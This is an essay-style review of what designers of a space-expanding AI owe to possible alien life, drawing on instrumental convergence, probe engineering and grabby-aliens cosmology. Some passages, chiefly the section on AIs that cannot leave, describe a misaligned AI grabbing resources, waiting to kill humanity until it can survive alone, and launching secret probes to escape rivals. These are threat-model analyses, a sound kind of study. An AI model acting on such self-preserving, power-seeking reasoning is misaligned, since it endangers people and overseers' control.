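# Moral responsibility toward alien life in the design of expansionist AI

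## The question and the ideas it rests on

An artificial intelligence (AI) that humans build might one day send spacecraft to other stars, and some of those stars may have planets where life exists or could arise. The moral question is what the AI's designers owe to that life, and what goals or limits they should therefore give the AI. The answer depends on both space ethics, which deals with right conduct beyond Earth, and AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems the goals their makers intend. Nobody has found alien life or built a craft that could settle another star system, so most of the subject is moral argument and physical modelling based on few observations.

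Suppose a probe from an Earth-built AI reaches a star with a belt of asteroids, a few dead rocky planets and one ocean world. Microbes fill the ocean, and animals with simple nervous systems feed on them. The probe's task is to build a factory, make copies of itself and send the copies to other stars. It needs metal and energy to do this, and the ocean world holds a great deal of metal.

If the AI behind the probe is *misaligned*, it pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. For example, a mistake in training might leave it trying to run as much computation as possible. The animals have no part in that goal, so even without any hostility toward them, the AI would spare them only if the asteroids were easier to mine or a living ocean were worth keeping for study.

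An AI that obeys human wishes is harder to predict, because its behavior depends on what people ask for. If they told it to protect any life it met, it would protect the ocean. If they asked for homes for their descendants and never thought about local animals, it might remake the planet for humans. The usual definition of an *aligned* AI requires more than obedience. Its goals must match what its makers, or humanity, would want after learning the facts and thinking them through. That reflection might well lead people to care about the ocean animals. But if it did not, the AI could be perfectly aligned and the animals would still die, because alignment concerns only the AI's relation to humans.

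An AI made to respect alien life would presumably leave the ocean world alone and mine the asteroids instead. But its designers would still have to turn "respect" into instructions a probe can follow. For example, they would have to decide whether it may dismantle a neighbouring planet if that slowly shifts the ocean world's orbit, and whether it should deflect a comet that is about to sterilise the ocean.

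### Why one probe matters

The worry is that an AI could damage planets across a whole galaxy rather than just one, and it comes from combining two ideas. The first is *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, which could perhaps design machines that humans cannot. The second is the *self-replicating probe*, or von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from local material. If every probe makes two successors, forty generations yield about a trillion probes, more than the number of stars in the Milky Way. In a paper on rival civilizations that spread between galaxies, the physicist S. Jay Olson repeats an older argument that such probes could fill the galaxy in far less time than its age. An *expansionist AI* is any AI, aligned or not, that spreads through space in this way to gain matter and energy.

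Physics does set an outer limit. The *reachable universe* is the region that a craft launched from Earth could ever reach, given the speed of light and the expansion of space. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, gives the distance as

$$r_{\max} = v \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{dt}{a(t)}$$

where $v$ is the craft's speed as a fraction of the speed of light, $t_0$ is the present, and $a(t)$ is the factor by which cosmic expansion has stretched distances compared with today. Because $a(t)$ grows so quickly, the integral adds up to a finite number even over endless time. At the speed of light it comes to about 16.7 billion light-years, measured in today's distances. A craft at half that speed gets half as far and so covers an eighth of the volume. That is still an enormous number of galaxies. The limit follows from well-supported cosmology,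 while the probes are a projection from technology that does not exist.

### Who could be harmed

A *moral patient* is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. On most views, a dog is a moral patient and a rock is not. Alien life may or may not qualify, and four cases need separate treatment because the reasons for sparing alien life differ between them.

People disagree most about microbial life. As far as anyone knows, microbes lack *sentience*, the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, so the reason to protect them would have to be the value of life as such, what scientists could learn, or what the microbes might evolve into. Van Belle (2026) reviews the field in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* and finds that most writers on the ethics of alien life grant moral status in its own right only to sentient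 beings, while others would protect all life. According to Cosmos' *Do we have the right to colonise other planets?*, few people would hesitate if only some native microbes stood between humanity and survival. That common intuition depends on survival being at stake, so it doesn't justify sacrificing microbes so that a probe can get slightly cheaper metal.

Sentient animals give a more familiar reason for restraint, because things can go badly for them. Anyone who thinks it is wrong to boil an octopus alive for no good purpose has trouble explaining why the same act would be fine on another planet. In practice, it is hard to tell which unfamiliar creatures are sentient.

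Civilizations also have plans, institutions and claims of their own. The astronomer Milan Ćirković argued that taking control of resources another intelligent species already holds would be an act of aggression. In *Against the Empire* (2008), he held that such acts would be even harder to justify in the far future than resource grabs on Earth are now. An expanding AI could also harm a civilization without touching its planet, by occupying every star that civilization might later have settled.

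Life that has not yet arisen is the strangest case. Crawford (2015), in *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, asked at what point in Earth's past, if any, it would have become wrong for aliens to colonise the planet, and noted that colonists would probably have prevented human evolution. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and for roughly two-thirds of that time it had life but no animals. A visitor who arrived at a random moment would most likely have found microbes or nothing, and a rule that protected only sentient beings would have allowed the visitor to colonise the planet. One planet's history is weak evidence about others, but it does show that a world that looks empty is not necessarily worthless.

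### Duties toward beings who may not exist

Nobody had confirmed life beyond Earth when Space Daily published *After nearly 70 years of searching, humanity has found no confirmed evidence* in September 2026, and no finding had changed that by December. The best candidate on Mars is a rock sample with minerals that microbes can produce but that also form without life. The mission's project scientist, quoted in JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025), could not rule out a lifeless origin. Laboratories on Earth may never test the sample, because a spending package that the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026 effectively cancels the programme to fetch it, according to Scientific American's *Mars sample that may contain evidence of life might never come home*.

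Astronomers reported signs of dimethyl sulfide, a gas that on Earth comes overwhelmingly from living things, on the planet K2-18 b. Several reanalyses disagreed, and *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes* (Tsai, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026) can explain the planet's atmosphere without the gas. A radio search of the same system found nothing artificial, but Space Daily's *The search for alien radio signals from K2-18b* (2026) notes that this rules out only a narrow range of what a civilization might do. *Biosignatures Of Resilient Spores Could Be Detected In Ice Grains* (Cowing, 2026) still refers to a "potential" biosphere in the oceans under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus.

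Ordinary morality already includes duties to beings who might not be there. A demolition crew has to check a building before it sets off the charges, and a crew that skips the check does wrong even if the building turns out to be empty, because it imposed a risk given what it knew. NASA acted on the same principle with its Galileo spacecraft. Ćirković recounts that the agency changed the craft's final path to avoid even a remote chance of carrying Earth organisms to Europa, where an ecosystem was purely hypothetical.

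The number of worlds at stake strengthens the case, up to a point. If each of $N$ planets independently has a chance $p$ of bearing life, the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^N$. With made-up figures of one in a billion for $p$ and ten billion planets for $N$, the expected number of living worlds is ten, and the chance of there being none is about one in 22,000. But nobody knows $p$, and an error in $p$ applies to every planet at once. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that life is too rare to have arisen anywhere else within reach should put the chance of harming anyone at roughly half, however large $N$ is. That risk is still high enough that nobody would let the demolition crew go ahead.

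A critic can object that this reasoning could rule out almost any action, since even a tiny chance of harm would be enough if the harm were large. This objection is strong against demands to give up whole galaxies on a bare possibility, but much weaker against easy precautions, such as looking before mining. How much caution the reasoning supports therefore depends on what must be given up, which may be little for a probe that can mine asteroids instead of an ocean world.

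Even if a probe looks before it acts, somebody has to decide in advance how it will respond to what it finds. Crawford, drawing on the astrobiologist Charles Cockell, argues that for the vast majority of planets in the galaxy, even finding out whether life is present will require instruments on the spot. Telescopes at home will not give the designers a list of planets to avoid. They would have to write the probe's instructions without knowing whom it will meet, and a correction from Earth could take thousands of years to arrive. Ćirković is more hopeful about civilizations, because he expects observers to be able to check their control of resources from afar or with miniature probes.

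The demolition case does not fit life that has not yet arisen. The crew doesn't know whether someone is already in the building, but with a lifeless but promising planet, the probe's choice helps determine whether anyone will ever live there. A person who believes that nobody can be wronged by never coming to exist can accept a strict duty to check for hidden inhabitants and still see nothing wrong in taking that planet. Others consider the loss of a whole future biosphere a great evil, whether or not it has a victim, and more telescope data would not resolve that disagreement.

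### How the question arose

Early writing on space settlement mostly asked what it would do for humans. The novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon discussed the purpose of settlement in a 1948 lecture to the British Interplanetary Society. *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man* (Crawford, 2012) describes his hope for a "Commonwealth of Worlds" in which diverse human and post-human peoples would develop their intellectual and spiritual powers. Stapledon also saw that the room for such a commonwealth would depend on whether other intelligent species already existed elsewhere.

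By the 1990s the ethics of space settlement had become a subject in its own right. Mars was its main case because, as Fogg (1999) explained, it might harbour primitive life and engineers might be able to make the whole planet habitable. He judged settlement by four theories of environmental ethics, which centre respectively on humans, on animals, on ecosystems and on leaving nature as it is. Where there is no alien life, only the last gave him grounds to object. The ethics of settling Mars therefore depended almost entirely on whether it had life. Space agencies already had rules, called *planetary protection*, to keep spacecraft from carrying organisms between worlds.

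Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck College in London, extended the discussion to other star systems. He had already separated the moral issues from the political ones in *Space, world government, and 'the end of history'* (Crawford, 1993), and he listed the moral ones in the 2015 paper. Besides his question about Earth's past, he asked whether colonising certain types of planet is always wrong, and what responsibilities an artificially intelligent probe would have. He said the mere possibility of alien life made such questions worth asking. He also suggested, conversely, that living things might have a duty to spread life to places without it, in case there is none anywhere else. Crawford favours expansion, but he left his questions open.

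Other writers were more wary. Ćirković asked whether humans or their descendants have any right to supplant alien biospheres, and answered that only sheer necessity could excuse it. He thought that necessity would never arise, because a civilization could stay compact and use its resources better. *Would contact with extraterrestrials benefit or harm humanity?* (2011) considered humans as a danger to other civilizations, though they had usually cast themselves as the possible victims of contact. It suggested that aliens who cared about all civilizations impartially might decide to harm humanity if they saw its rapid growth as a threat to the rest.

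AI entered the discussion separately, through Olson, who took from AI theory the claim that a powerful AI will tend to seek resources whatever its final goal, unless its designers carefully prevent it. Even a species with no worldly ambitions could then start a cosmic expansion by accident, through one badly designed superintelligence, and Olson suggested that such accidents might be among the largest observable phenomena in the universe. He was interested in the geometry of expansion, however. His model treats other expanding civilizations as rivals that limit how much space a latecomer can occupy, and leaves out life that stays at home. Later writers took up moral duties. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for instance, proposed that AI should respect norms that powerful civilizations elsewhere may share. Van Belle reports that most writers on alien life see no need for an entirely new morality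 and think existing ideas of justice can be extended to aliens and even AI.

### From the ocean world to the design of an AI

Whether any of this should change how people build AI depends on several further questions. The reasons for and against expansion come first, because an Earth-built AI that stayed near home would pose little threat to distant life. If it would expand, the damage depends on how many inhabited worlds it could reach and what an AI with no regard for life would do to them. That damage affects how much it matters to prevent misaligned AI. The usual case for prevention counts what humans would lose. Including aliens could make the total loss larger, or change it in less obvious ways if they would otherwise have used the same stars well.

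Preventing misalignment might not be enough, as the example of the obedient probe shows. An AI can protect only the moral patients it recognises, and nobody yet knows whether human values, if an AI carried them out faithfully, would include much concern for creatures like the ocean animals. Current planetary protection rules offer some evidence of what people will do for life they have never seen. Good intentions also don't settle whether a powerful visitor should rescue alien animals from disease and predators or leave them alone, or what limits its probes should obey in either case. Designers who had answered these questions would still have to build concern for beings nobody has met into an AI's goals and keep it there through many generations of copies.

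## Would an Earth-origin AI expand or stay near home?

An AI had a reason to send the probe to the ocean world. Many writers on the subject think a powerful AI with almost any goals would have such a reason, and physicists' estimates suggest that the trip would take few resources.

### Why most goals favour more matter

The case for expansion begins with *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits the idea mainly to a 2008 paper by Omohundro and a 2012 paper by Bostrom. An AI that proves theorems and an AI that simulates happy minds both need computers, which take metal and energy. An observer who knew nothing else about these AIs could still guess that they would try to get more of both resources. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists resource acquisition, self-protection and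 self-improvement as goals that capable systems might develop whatever their final aims.

An AI will not necessarily take resources just because they would be useful to it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, notes that money would help with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An argument that an AI would take everything it could must show that the AI has no competing values strong enough to stop it, and Thorstad finds no argument that does.

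His objection is about AI on Earth, and it is weaker in space. Unlike a bank, an asteroid belt around another star probably has no owners or customers, so ordinary human scruples wouldn't stop an AI from mining it. The AI would need some further value to refrain, such as concern for what might evolve there.

Tarsney tried to make instrumental convergence precise by modelling an AI as an agent that maximises expected utility in a branching tree of choices. He represented ignorance about the AI's goals by drawing its utility function at random. In this model, power is useful for most goals. But many pairs of options can't be ranked by power, because each keeps open some outcomes that the other closes off, so the theory makes no prediction about them. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and an AI that ran the solar system's industry might be one.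 However, a trained AI's goals are not drawn at random, and training could favour modest ones.

### What expansion would cost

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) works out what it would take to send probes to every reachable galaxy. It assumes that engineers can eventually copy anything nature does and automate any task that anyone can perform. The second assumption is close to a description of advanced AI.

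Their plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the energy goes to launching rock into space, where factories turn half of it into mirrors and generators orbiting the Sun. Each batch takes five years to process and place. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining, so the power supply grows exponentially. Mercury is used up after 31 years, with most of the loss in the last four. The result is a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of collectors that captures much of a star's output.

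The payload is a 30-gram self-replicating machine that can also build other equipment. Armstrong and Sandberg defended this tiny mass by pointing to acorns, which can weigh a gram and build a tree that makes more acorns. As an upper limit they took a cautious 1980 design of 500 tonnes. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, fire the probes, so each probe needs fuel only to brake. The required mass follows from the relativistic rocket equation:

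$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} = \exp\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(\Delta v/c)}{I/c}\right)$$

Here $m_0$ is the mass before braking, $m_1$ the mass that arrives, $\Delta v$ the speed to shed, $c$ the speed of light, and $I$ a measure of the rocket's efficiency expressed as a speed. For nuclear fission $I/c$ is about 0.04, for fusion 0.08 and for antimatter 0.57. Because of the exponential, a fission rocket that can stop the payload from half the speed of light weighs about 31 tonnes, while one that can stop it from 80% of the speed of light weighs 32 million tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore matched each speed to a rocket that could brake from it.

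Dust is the other hazard. At 99% of light speed, hitting a grain of about a billionth of a gram releases as much energy as a grenade. They allowed 40 probes per galaxy at that speed and two at the slower speeds. The last column below shows how long the launch would need the swarm's entire output.

| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Probe mass | Greatest distance (billion light-years) | Galaxies reached | Probes launched | Launch energy, as swarm output |
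|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |

Olson's formula assumes that a craft keeps a constant speed relative to the galaxies it passes, but a coasting probe loses speed relative to them as space expands. The slower probes therefore fall well short of the distances the formula gives. On arrival, each payload would build its own swarm and send copies to the stars of its new galaxy, so two or three generations could reach nearly every star.

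With the 500-tonne payload, the launches would use between about 900 and 11,000 years of the swarm's output, still brief on a cosmic scale. Armstrong and Sandberg considered dust and rocket efficiency their weakest assumptions. Ten times as much large dust would make it hard to leave our small group of galaxies. By their formula, the number of probes for the farthest galaxies would rise from 40 to roughly 700 trillion. No one has shown that a 30-gram machine could survive for billions of years and then rebuild an industry. The calculation strongly supports the view that energy would not be the obstacle, but it offers much weaker support for the view that the machines would work.

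### Deadlines and defectors

An AI that wants distant galaxies has a reason to leave early, because cosmic expansion is carrying them away. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017) notes that most of the matter a civilization could colonise will eventually be lost to it. But the proportion lost by waiting a million years is small. By Olson's formula, the delay reduces the farthest distance reachable at light speed, 16.7 billion light-years, by about a million light-years, and the reachable volume by about 0.02%. That volume contains hundreds of thousands of galaxies, but an AI could spend the million years deciding whether to expand and still reach nearly all the rest.

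Unused resources are a stronger reason to expand quickly. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (Ellery, 2025) repeats Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies means the loss of about $10^{14}$ potential human lives. That estimate matters only to an AI or a person that counts lives never lived as losses.

Even if most AIs preferred to stay home, a few might not. Suppose 300 independent AIs or human groups could launch probes, and each had a 1% chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one would want to is $1 - 0.99^{300}$, or about 95%. Armstrong and Sandberg identify existing human candidates, including space enthusiasts, some religious groups, and utilitarians who want to spread value through the universe. Others might want to escape a dominant power, and a few fast probes could get away before anyone worked out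 where they had gone.

This "one defector" argument comes from debates about why nobody has seen aliens, where the potential defectors are separate civilizations that never met. AIs from Earth would be less independent of one another. If 300 copies of one model share its goals, they count as roughly one decision-maker.

A dominant AI could also stop its rivals from expanding. This would be easiest while everyone lived around one star, since launches on the scale Armstrong and Sandberg describe need huge power plants and visible guns. It would be much harder once rivals had spread to several stars. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the surest way to prevent escapes would then be to get everywhere first with "police probes". That would still be expansion, because the AI would fill other galaxies with machines even if it had no use for them. It might be fairly harmless for the ocean world, since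 a police probe could sit on an asteroid and leave the animals alone. To keep Earth's machines at home, a dominant AI would have to gain control early and then keep it.

### Goals with limits

A *resource-satiable goal* is nearly fulfilled with limited resources, so that more adds little. A simple way to represent one is

$$U(R) = \frac{R}{R+K}$$

where $R$ is the amount of matter and energy the AI controls and $K$ is the amount that satisfies half of its goal. If $K$ is a thousandth of the solar system's resources, the solar system alone brings $U$ to about 0.999. Every other galaxy together would add less than 0.001. A 1-in-500 chance that distant colonies would turn into rivals and ruin everything would then be enough reason not to found them. But if the AI saw a 1-in-100 chance of disaster at home, backups around other stars might be worth the risk.

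Goals can also be limited in time or place. An AI that cares only about the next three years gains nothing from the nearest star beyond the Sun, which is more than four light-years away. Discounting has a similar effect. If an AI values each year 1% less than the one before, it gives a reward 10,000 years away less than $10^{-43}$ of its full weight, and even billions of galaxies cannot make up for that. Sandberg and colleagues expect advanced civilizations to discount much less, partly because heavy discounters would never start such long projects.

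An AI that cares only about Earth might still want distant outposts to warn it of rivals. If it is indifferent to what happens elsewhere, it has no reason to stop another AI from leaving. The most powerful AI's limited goals would therefore keep everyone near Earth only if it also saw expansion by others as a threat.

### AIs that cannot leave, or dare not

A misaligned AI might destroy humanity before it could survive without people. Designing a pathogen is mostly intellectual work, but keeping computers running afterwards would require mines, power stations, chip factories and robots to repair them. An AI that killed everyone before it could maintain all this might stop working when the electricity failed. No one from Earth would then be left to defect, unless another intelligent species evolved.

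A capable AI would foresee the problem with this route. Self-preservation is useful for most goals, so the AI would probably wait until it no longer needed people. It would act too soon only if it miscalculated, felt rushed by a rival, or did not care whether it survived. Developers who train AIs not to resist shutdown could unintentionally make such indifference more common.

Several AIs of similar strength might instead keep one another at home, each ready to destroy any launcher the others built. Let $d$ be the chance that the others intercept a secret launch, $L$ the loss to an AI that gets caught, and $G$ the gain if it succeeds. The threat works as long as

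$$dL > (1-d)G.$$

If the gain $G$ is a thousand times the loss, interception has to be more than 99.9% reliable to deter the AI. An AI whose goals can be fully satisfied has a small $G$ and is easy to deter, but $G$ could be enormous for an AI that always wants more.

Rivalry could just as well start a race. Armstrong and Sandberg describe civilizations that would each be happy to leave the universe empty but launch anyway for fear that someone else will do it first. Ellery also stresses the first mover's advantage. Even if AIs watched each other closely enough to deter secret launches and avoid a race, they could still agree to divide the galaxies between them and launch together.

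### Compact, slow and patient civilizations

Ćirković offers the fullest case for staying compact. He contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps spreading to gain resources, with a "city-state", which stays in or near its home system and concentrates on using its resources efficiently. He argues that humans spread over the Earth partly because natural selection favoured creatures that had many children and filled every available habitat. Machine minds would not have inherited those drives. Distance would also slow their thinking, since a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. They would also have plenty of energy without expanding. Fusion releases less than 1% of a star's mass as energy, and Ćirković estimates that the gravity of a dead star could supply at least ten times as much.

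The point about biology removes one motive for expansion but not instrumental convergence, since an AI with no urge to reproduce could still recognise that more matter would help it. Efficiency does not remove the incentive to expand either, because an AI that gets twice as much computation from each tonne of metal also gains twice as much from the next tonne. Distance is a better argument for staying near home, but it depends on the AI's goal. Remote galaxies are almost useless for a goal that needs one tightly connected mind, but as good as anywhere else for a goal that consists of many separate happy minds. Ćirković also mentions that efficient neighbours might hold back a would-be empire, in which case an alien city-state could block an AI from Earth.

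Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* that human populations whose consumption grows exponentially eventually slow down or collapse, and that civilizations in space may do the same. Arithmetic supports part of this argument. If consumption grew 1% a year, it would multiply by about $10^{43}$ in 10,000 years, but the galaxy has only some 250 billion stars, and no craft could reach new ones fast enough to keep up.

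But this limits how fast a civilization can grow, and gives little evidence about how far it can spread. Haqq-Misra and Baum accept that slow-growing civilizations might still send out small probes. A collapse after the expansion would also come too late to save the ocean animals.

An AI might also stay inactive to wait for a colder universe. Erasing one bit of information at temperature $T$ uses at least $kT\ln 2$ of energy, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will have cooled to the lowest temperature it can usefully reach. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that the same energy would then allow about $10^{30}$ times as much computation. At that point, the mass-energy of the Earth alone would support more computation than that of the entire observable universe would today.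 They call the strategy *aestivation*, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

Sandberg and colleagues allow in a footnote that some civilizations with bounded goals might simply wait at home. In their main scenario, however, the civilization expands to secure raw materials before it sleeps. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the need to sleep. They argue that a computer can dump its waste heat into any convenient cold object, so it can work now without reducing what it can compute later, until its owners control all accessible matter and have used up the temperature differences within it. The cooling of space would then be another reason to seize more matter, including cold, inert matter that seems worthless today. If this is right, an AI with large computing goals would gain from starting at once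 and taking as much as it could. Sandberg and colleagues also concede that a single unusual civilization, or a group within one, could ignore any argument for waiting.

### Quiet expansion

An AI might also expand without taking much. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that the decisive step is a technological threshold he calls autonomous AI-cosmoindustry, meaning industry beyond the home planet that AI can maintain and extend with little biological help. It requires six capabilities:

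- AI that can plan and manage long projects without constant supervision
- robots that build, maintain and repair
- processing of local ice, metal and rock
- manufacture of at least some critical components away from the home planet
- computers and archives that run for centuries
- launchers that give a probe a reasonable chance of reaching a nearby star

Humanity has only early versions of some of these. Ivliev guesses that the threshold is 50 to 200 years away but admits nobody can predict the date with confidence.

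Past the threshold, sending a probe takes very little energy. A 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed has $4.5 \times 10^{13}$ joules of kinetic energy, about what sunlight delivers to one square kilometre near Earth in nine hours, not counting braking and losses. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover the roughly 10,000 target systems within 100 light-years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

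Ivliev says a civilization should do this when

$$pV > c$$

where $p$ is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would wipe it out if it had no backups, $V$ is the value it places on its own survival and knowledge, and $c$ is the cost as a share of its energy budget. Since $c$ is tiny, almost any concern for survival seems to justify a few probes. But the condition assumes that backups remove the whole risk and that they create no new one. A more careful version would multiply $V$ by the reduction in risk, then subtract the danger that a distant colony becomes hostile. An AI that worried about rivals could reasonably stay home even if the probes were free.

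Ivliev expects the expansion to be quiet, with small probes that limit their own copying, use little energy and keep away from living worlds. The ocean animals might never notice them. He also argues that universal restraint is unstable, because civilizations have different values and restraint fails if even one of them expands. The same reasoning gives reason to doubt that all expansion would be quiet. If one AI among many tries to gather as much matter as possible, the others' restraint will protect the ocean world only if they can stop that AI.

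### What would decide the matter

Whether an AI would expand depends largely on whether extra matter would keep furthering its goal, even at the scale of galaxies. Ordinary training reveals little about this because no AI in training gets the chance to acquire a star. Until that chance arrived, an AI whose goal required only enough computing power for its tasks could behave identically to one whose goal called for as much as possible. Thorstad describes a similar case on a small scale, in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys and it learned to pursue the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

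Thorstad thinks such failures mostly affect simple systems and become rarer as training covers more situations. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it rejected his suggestion of giving everyone tumours for research. This refusal is weak evidence about what an AI would do if it controlled a solar system, but it does suggest that AIs trained on human writing can pick up values that compete with their assigned goal. It is less clear whether those values would restrain an AI among apparently empty stars, since most human writing treats such places as open for anyone to claim.

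The number of independent decision-makers matters too. If one AI controls all launches, its goals determine whether expansion happens, and developers who wanted to limit expansion would have to get only that system right. If rival companies and governments control many AIs, the most expansionist one may determine the outcome unless the others can stop it.

Calculating how much misaligned AI would harm other civilizations requires a probability that it would expand. A value of 0.5 is a convenient assumption, but no experiment or model supports it over 0.2 or 0.9. The true figure probably depends a great deal on when misaligned AIs take over. If they do so while humans still run the mines and power stations, many of them might never leave Earth. If robots are already doing that work, an AI that wanted to expand would have most of what it needed.

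## How many inhabited worlds an expansion would reach

Suppose an AI does leave Earth and keeps going. The number of inhabited worlds it reaches depends on how common life is and on how far the AI gets before it meets another civilization coming the other way. As a formula,

$$N = \frac{4}{3}\pi R^3 g f$$

where $R$ is the radius of the region the AI ends up with, $g$ is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, and $f$ is the average number of inhabited worlds per galaxy. Astronomers can estimate $g$ by counting. Nobody knows $f$, and $R$ depends on rivals nobody has seen.

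The two unknowns are partly linked. If civilizations are common and many of them expand, the AI will soon meet one, so $R$ will be small. But microbes don't launch probes, so they could be common even if $R$ is very large.

### The grabby aliens model

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates how far apart expanding civilizations are. Unlike *quiet* civilizations, the paper's *loud* or "grabby" ones all spread at the same speed, visibly change the regions they occupy and keep other civilizations like ours from arising there. An AI from Earth that rebuilt galaxies would count as loud.

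The model is meant to solve a puzzle about when humanity appeared. Most stars are smaller than the Sun and last longer, some of them for trillions of years. If their planets can support advanced life, nearly all of it should appear long after today, and humans look strangely early. Hanson and colleagues suggest that loud civilizations will soon fill the universe, leaving no empty space where new ones could arise. If so, humanity's date is fairly typical of civilizations that arise before then.

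The first of the model's three parameters is a power, $n$, from an older theory by the physicist Brandon Carter. In that theory, a *hard step* is an evolutionary transition that would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If advanced life needs $n$ hard steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within a time $T$ is proportional to $T^n$. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is 64 times as likely to complete them.

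Earth's history gives a rough estimate of $n$, the number of hard steps. On the rare planets that complete them all, each step and the time left over at the end should take about an equal share of the habitable period, which for Earth is about 5.4 billion years. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left here, which implies about four hard steps. But life seems to have appeared within about the first 0.4 billion years, which implies about twelve. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value and consider anything from three to twelve plausible.

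The second parameter sets how soon loud civilizations appear. To estimate it, Hanson and colleagues assume that if humans founded a loud civilization, its starting date would be a random draw from the starting dates of all loud civilizations. The assumption does not require humans to expand. In their analogy, someone on a strange planet can estimate its gravity without jumping, from how high they think they could jump.

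The third is the speed of expansion, which they infer from the absence of visible alien civilizations. By the time a typical loud civilization starts, others already hold a third to a half of the universe. If these civilizations spread slowly, their territories should look huge from Earth. If they spread at close to the speed of light, they arrive soon after their first light does, so few observers see them coming. Speeds below about a third of the speed of light are therefore very unlikely under the model.

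With these values, each loud civilization ends up with between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and humanity's descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. At the galaxy density Hanson and colleagues use, those territories would be spheres with radii of about 230 million to 1.5 billion light-years, and neighbouring home worlds would be about twice that distance apart.

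The model also limits how common quiet civilizations can be. Suppose there are six hard steps, expansion is near light speed, and each quiet civilization lasts a million years. We should then expect at least one other quiet civilization to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 quiet civilizations for every loud one. We should expect one to exist there now only if the ratio exceeds ten million. Anyone who thinks humanity has a good chance of expanding should therefore expect few quiet neighbours.

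At a ratio of 10,000, about 10,000 quiet civilizations would still arise in the average loud territory. But if their births are spread over five billion years and each lasts a million years, only about two are alive at any one time, so even at this ratio an expanding AI would reach very few living civilizations.

### Related models and a replication

Hanson and colleagues took much of their approach from Olson, who had used the date of humanity's appearance and the absence of visible expanders to estimate how often expanders appear and how fast they travel. Olson's *Expanding cosmological civilizations on the back of an envelope* (2018) shows that expanders could already fill a substantial part of the universe without any being visible from Earth. His earlier *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations* (2015) is also consistent with there being no expanders.

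Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, leaves out the hard steps and assumes that expansions start at a constant rate in every galaxy. The fraction of the universe they have filled is then

$$F = 1 - e^{-X}$$

where $X$ is the average number of expansions that would have reached a given galaxy by now. With probes at a tenth of light speed, half the universe would be full today if about one expansion had started per million galaxies. Near light speed, one per billion galaxies would be enough. A tenfold increase in the rate takes the filled fraction from 50% to 99.9%.

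The universe would therefore be partly full today only if the rate fell in a fairly narrow range. Outside that range, the universe would be almost entirely unclaimed or almost entirely taken. The grabby aliens model gives a half-full universe because it assumes that humanity appeared at a typical time, and typical civilizations in that model appear while the universe is still filling.

In 2022, Tristan Cook replicated the Hanson team's analysis and tested how much estimates of the number of loud civilizations depend on the rule used to reason from our own existence. One rule favours theories on which many observers are in our exact position. Using it, Cook became almost certain that there are many loud civilizations. Another rule treats us as a random draw from the civilizations that exist. Hanson's team had implicitly used this second rule, but Cook concluded from it that there are probably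 no loud civilizations in the region we could reach.

Hanson replied in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument* that Cook's starting assumptions already favoured few hard steps and short-lived planets, which leave little for a deadline to explain. Cook also tried a wider range of planet lifetimes and still found a 60% probability of fewer than one loud civilization per observable universe. Hanson's defence is reasonable, but it shows that the deadline is one of several ways to explain when we appeared. How much weight that explanation deserves depends on one's prior beliefs about planets and evolution.

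### Is humanity's early date good evidence?

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that evolution had no hard steps. On their account, Earth's surface was at first unsuitable for some of the stages that led to humans, which became possible only as the environment changed. The timing of human origins would then reflect the planet's history, and the power law would no longer be justified.

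In *Kipping on Grabby Aliens*, Hanson argues that if intelligence is nearly inevitable on planets like Earth, the sky can look empty only if a civilization has an extremely small chance of ever becoming visible from far away. Ivliev points out that the empty sky is evidence against loud expansion but not against quiet machines. Hanson and colleagues accept that if alien territories look only slightly different from untouched space, the sky provides no evidence of how fast those territories expand.

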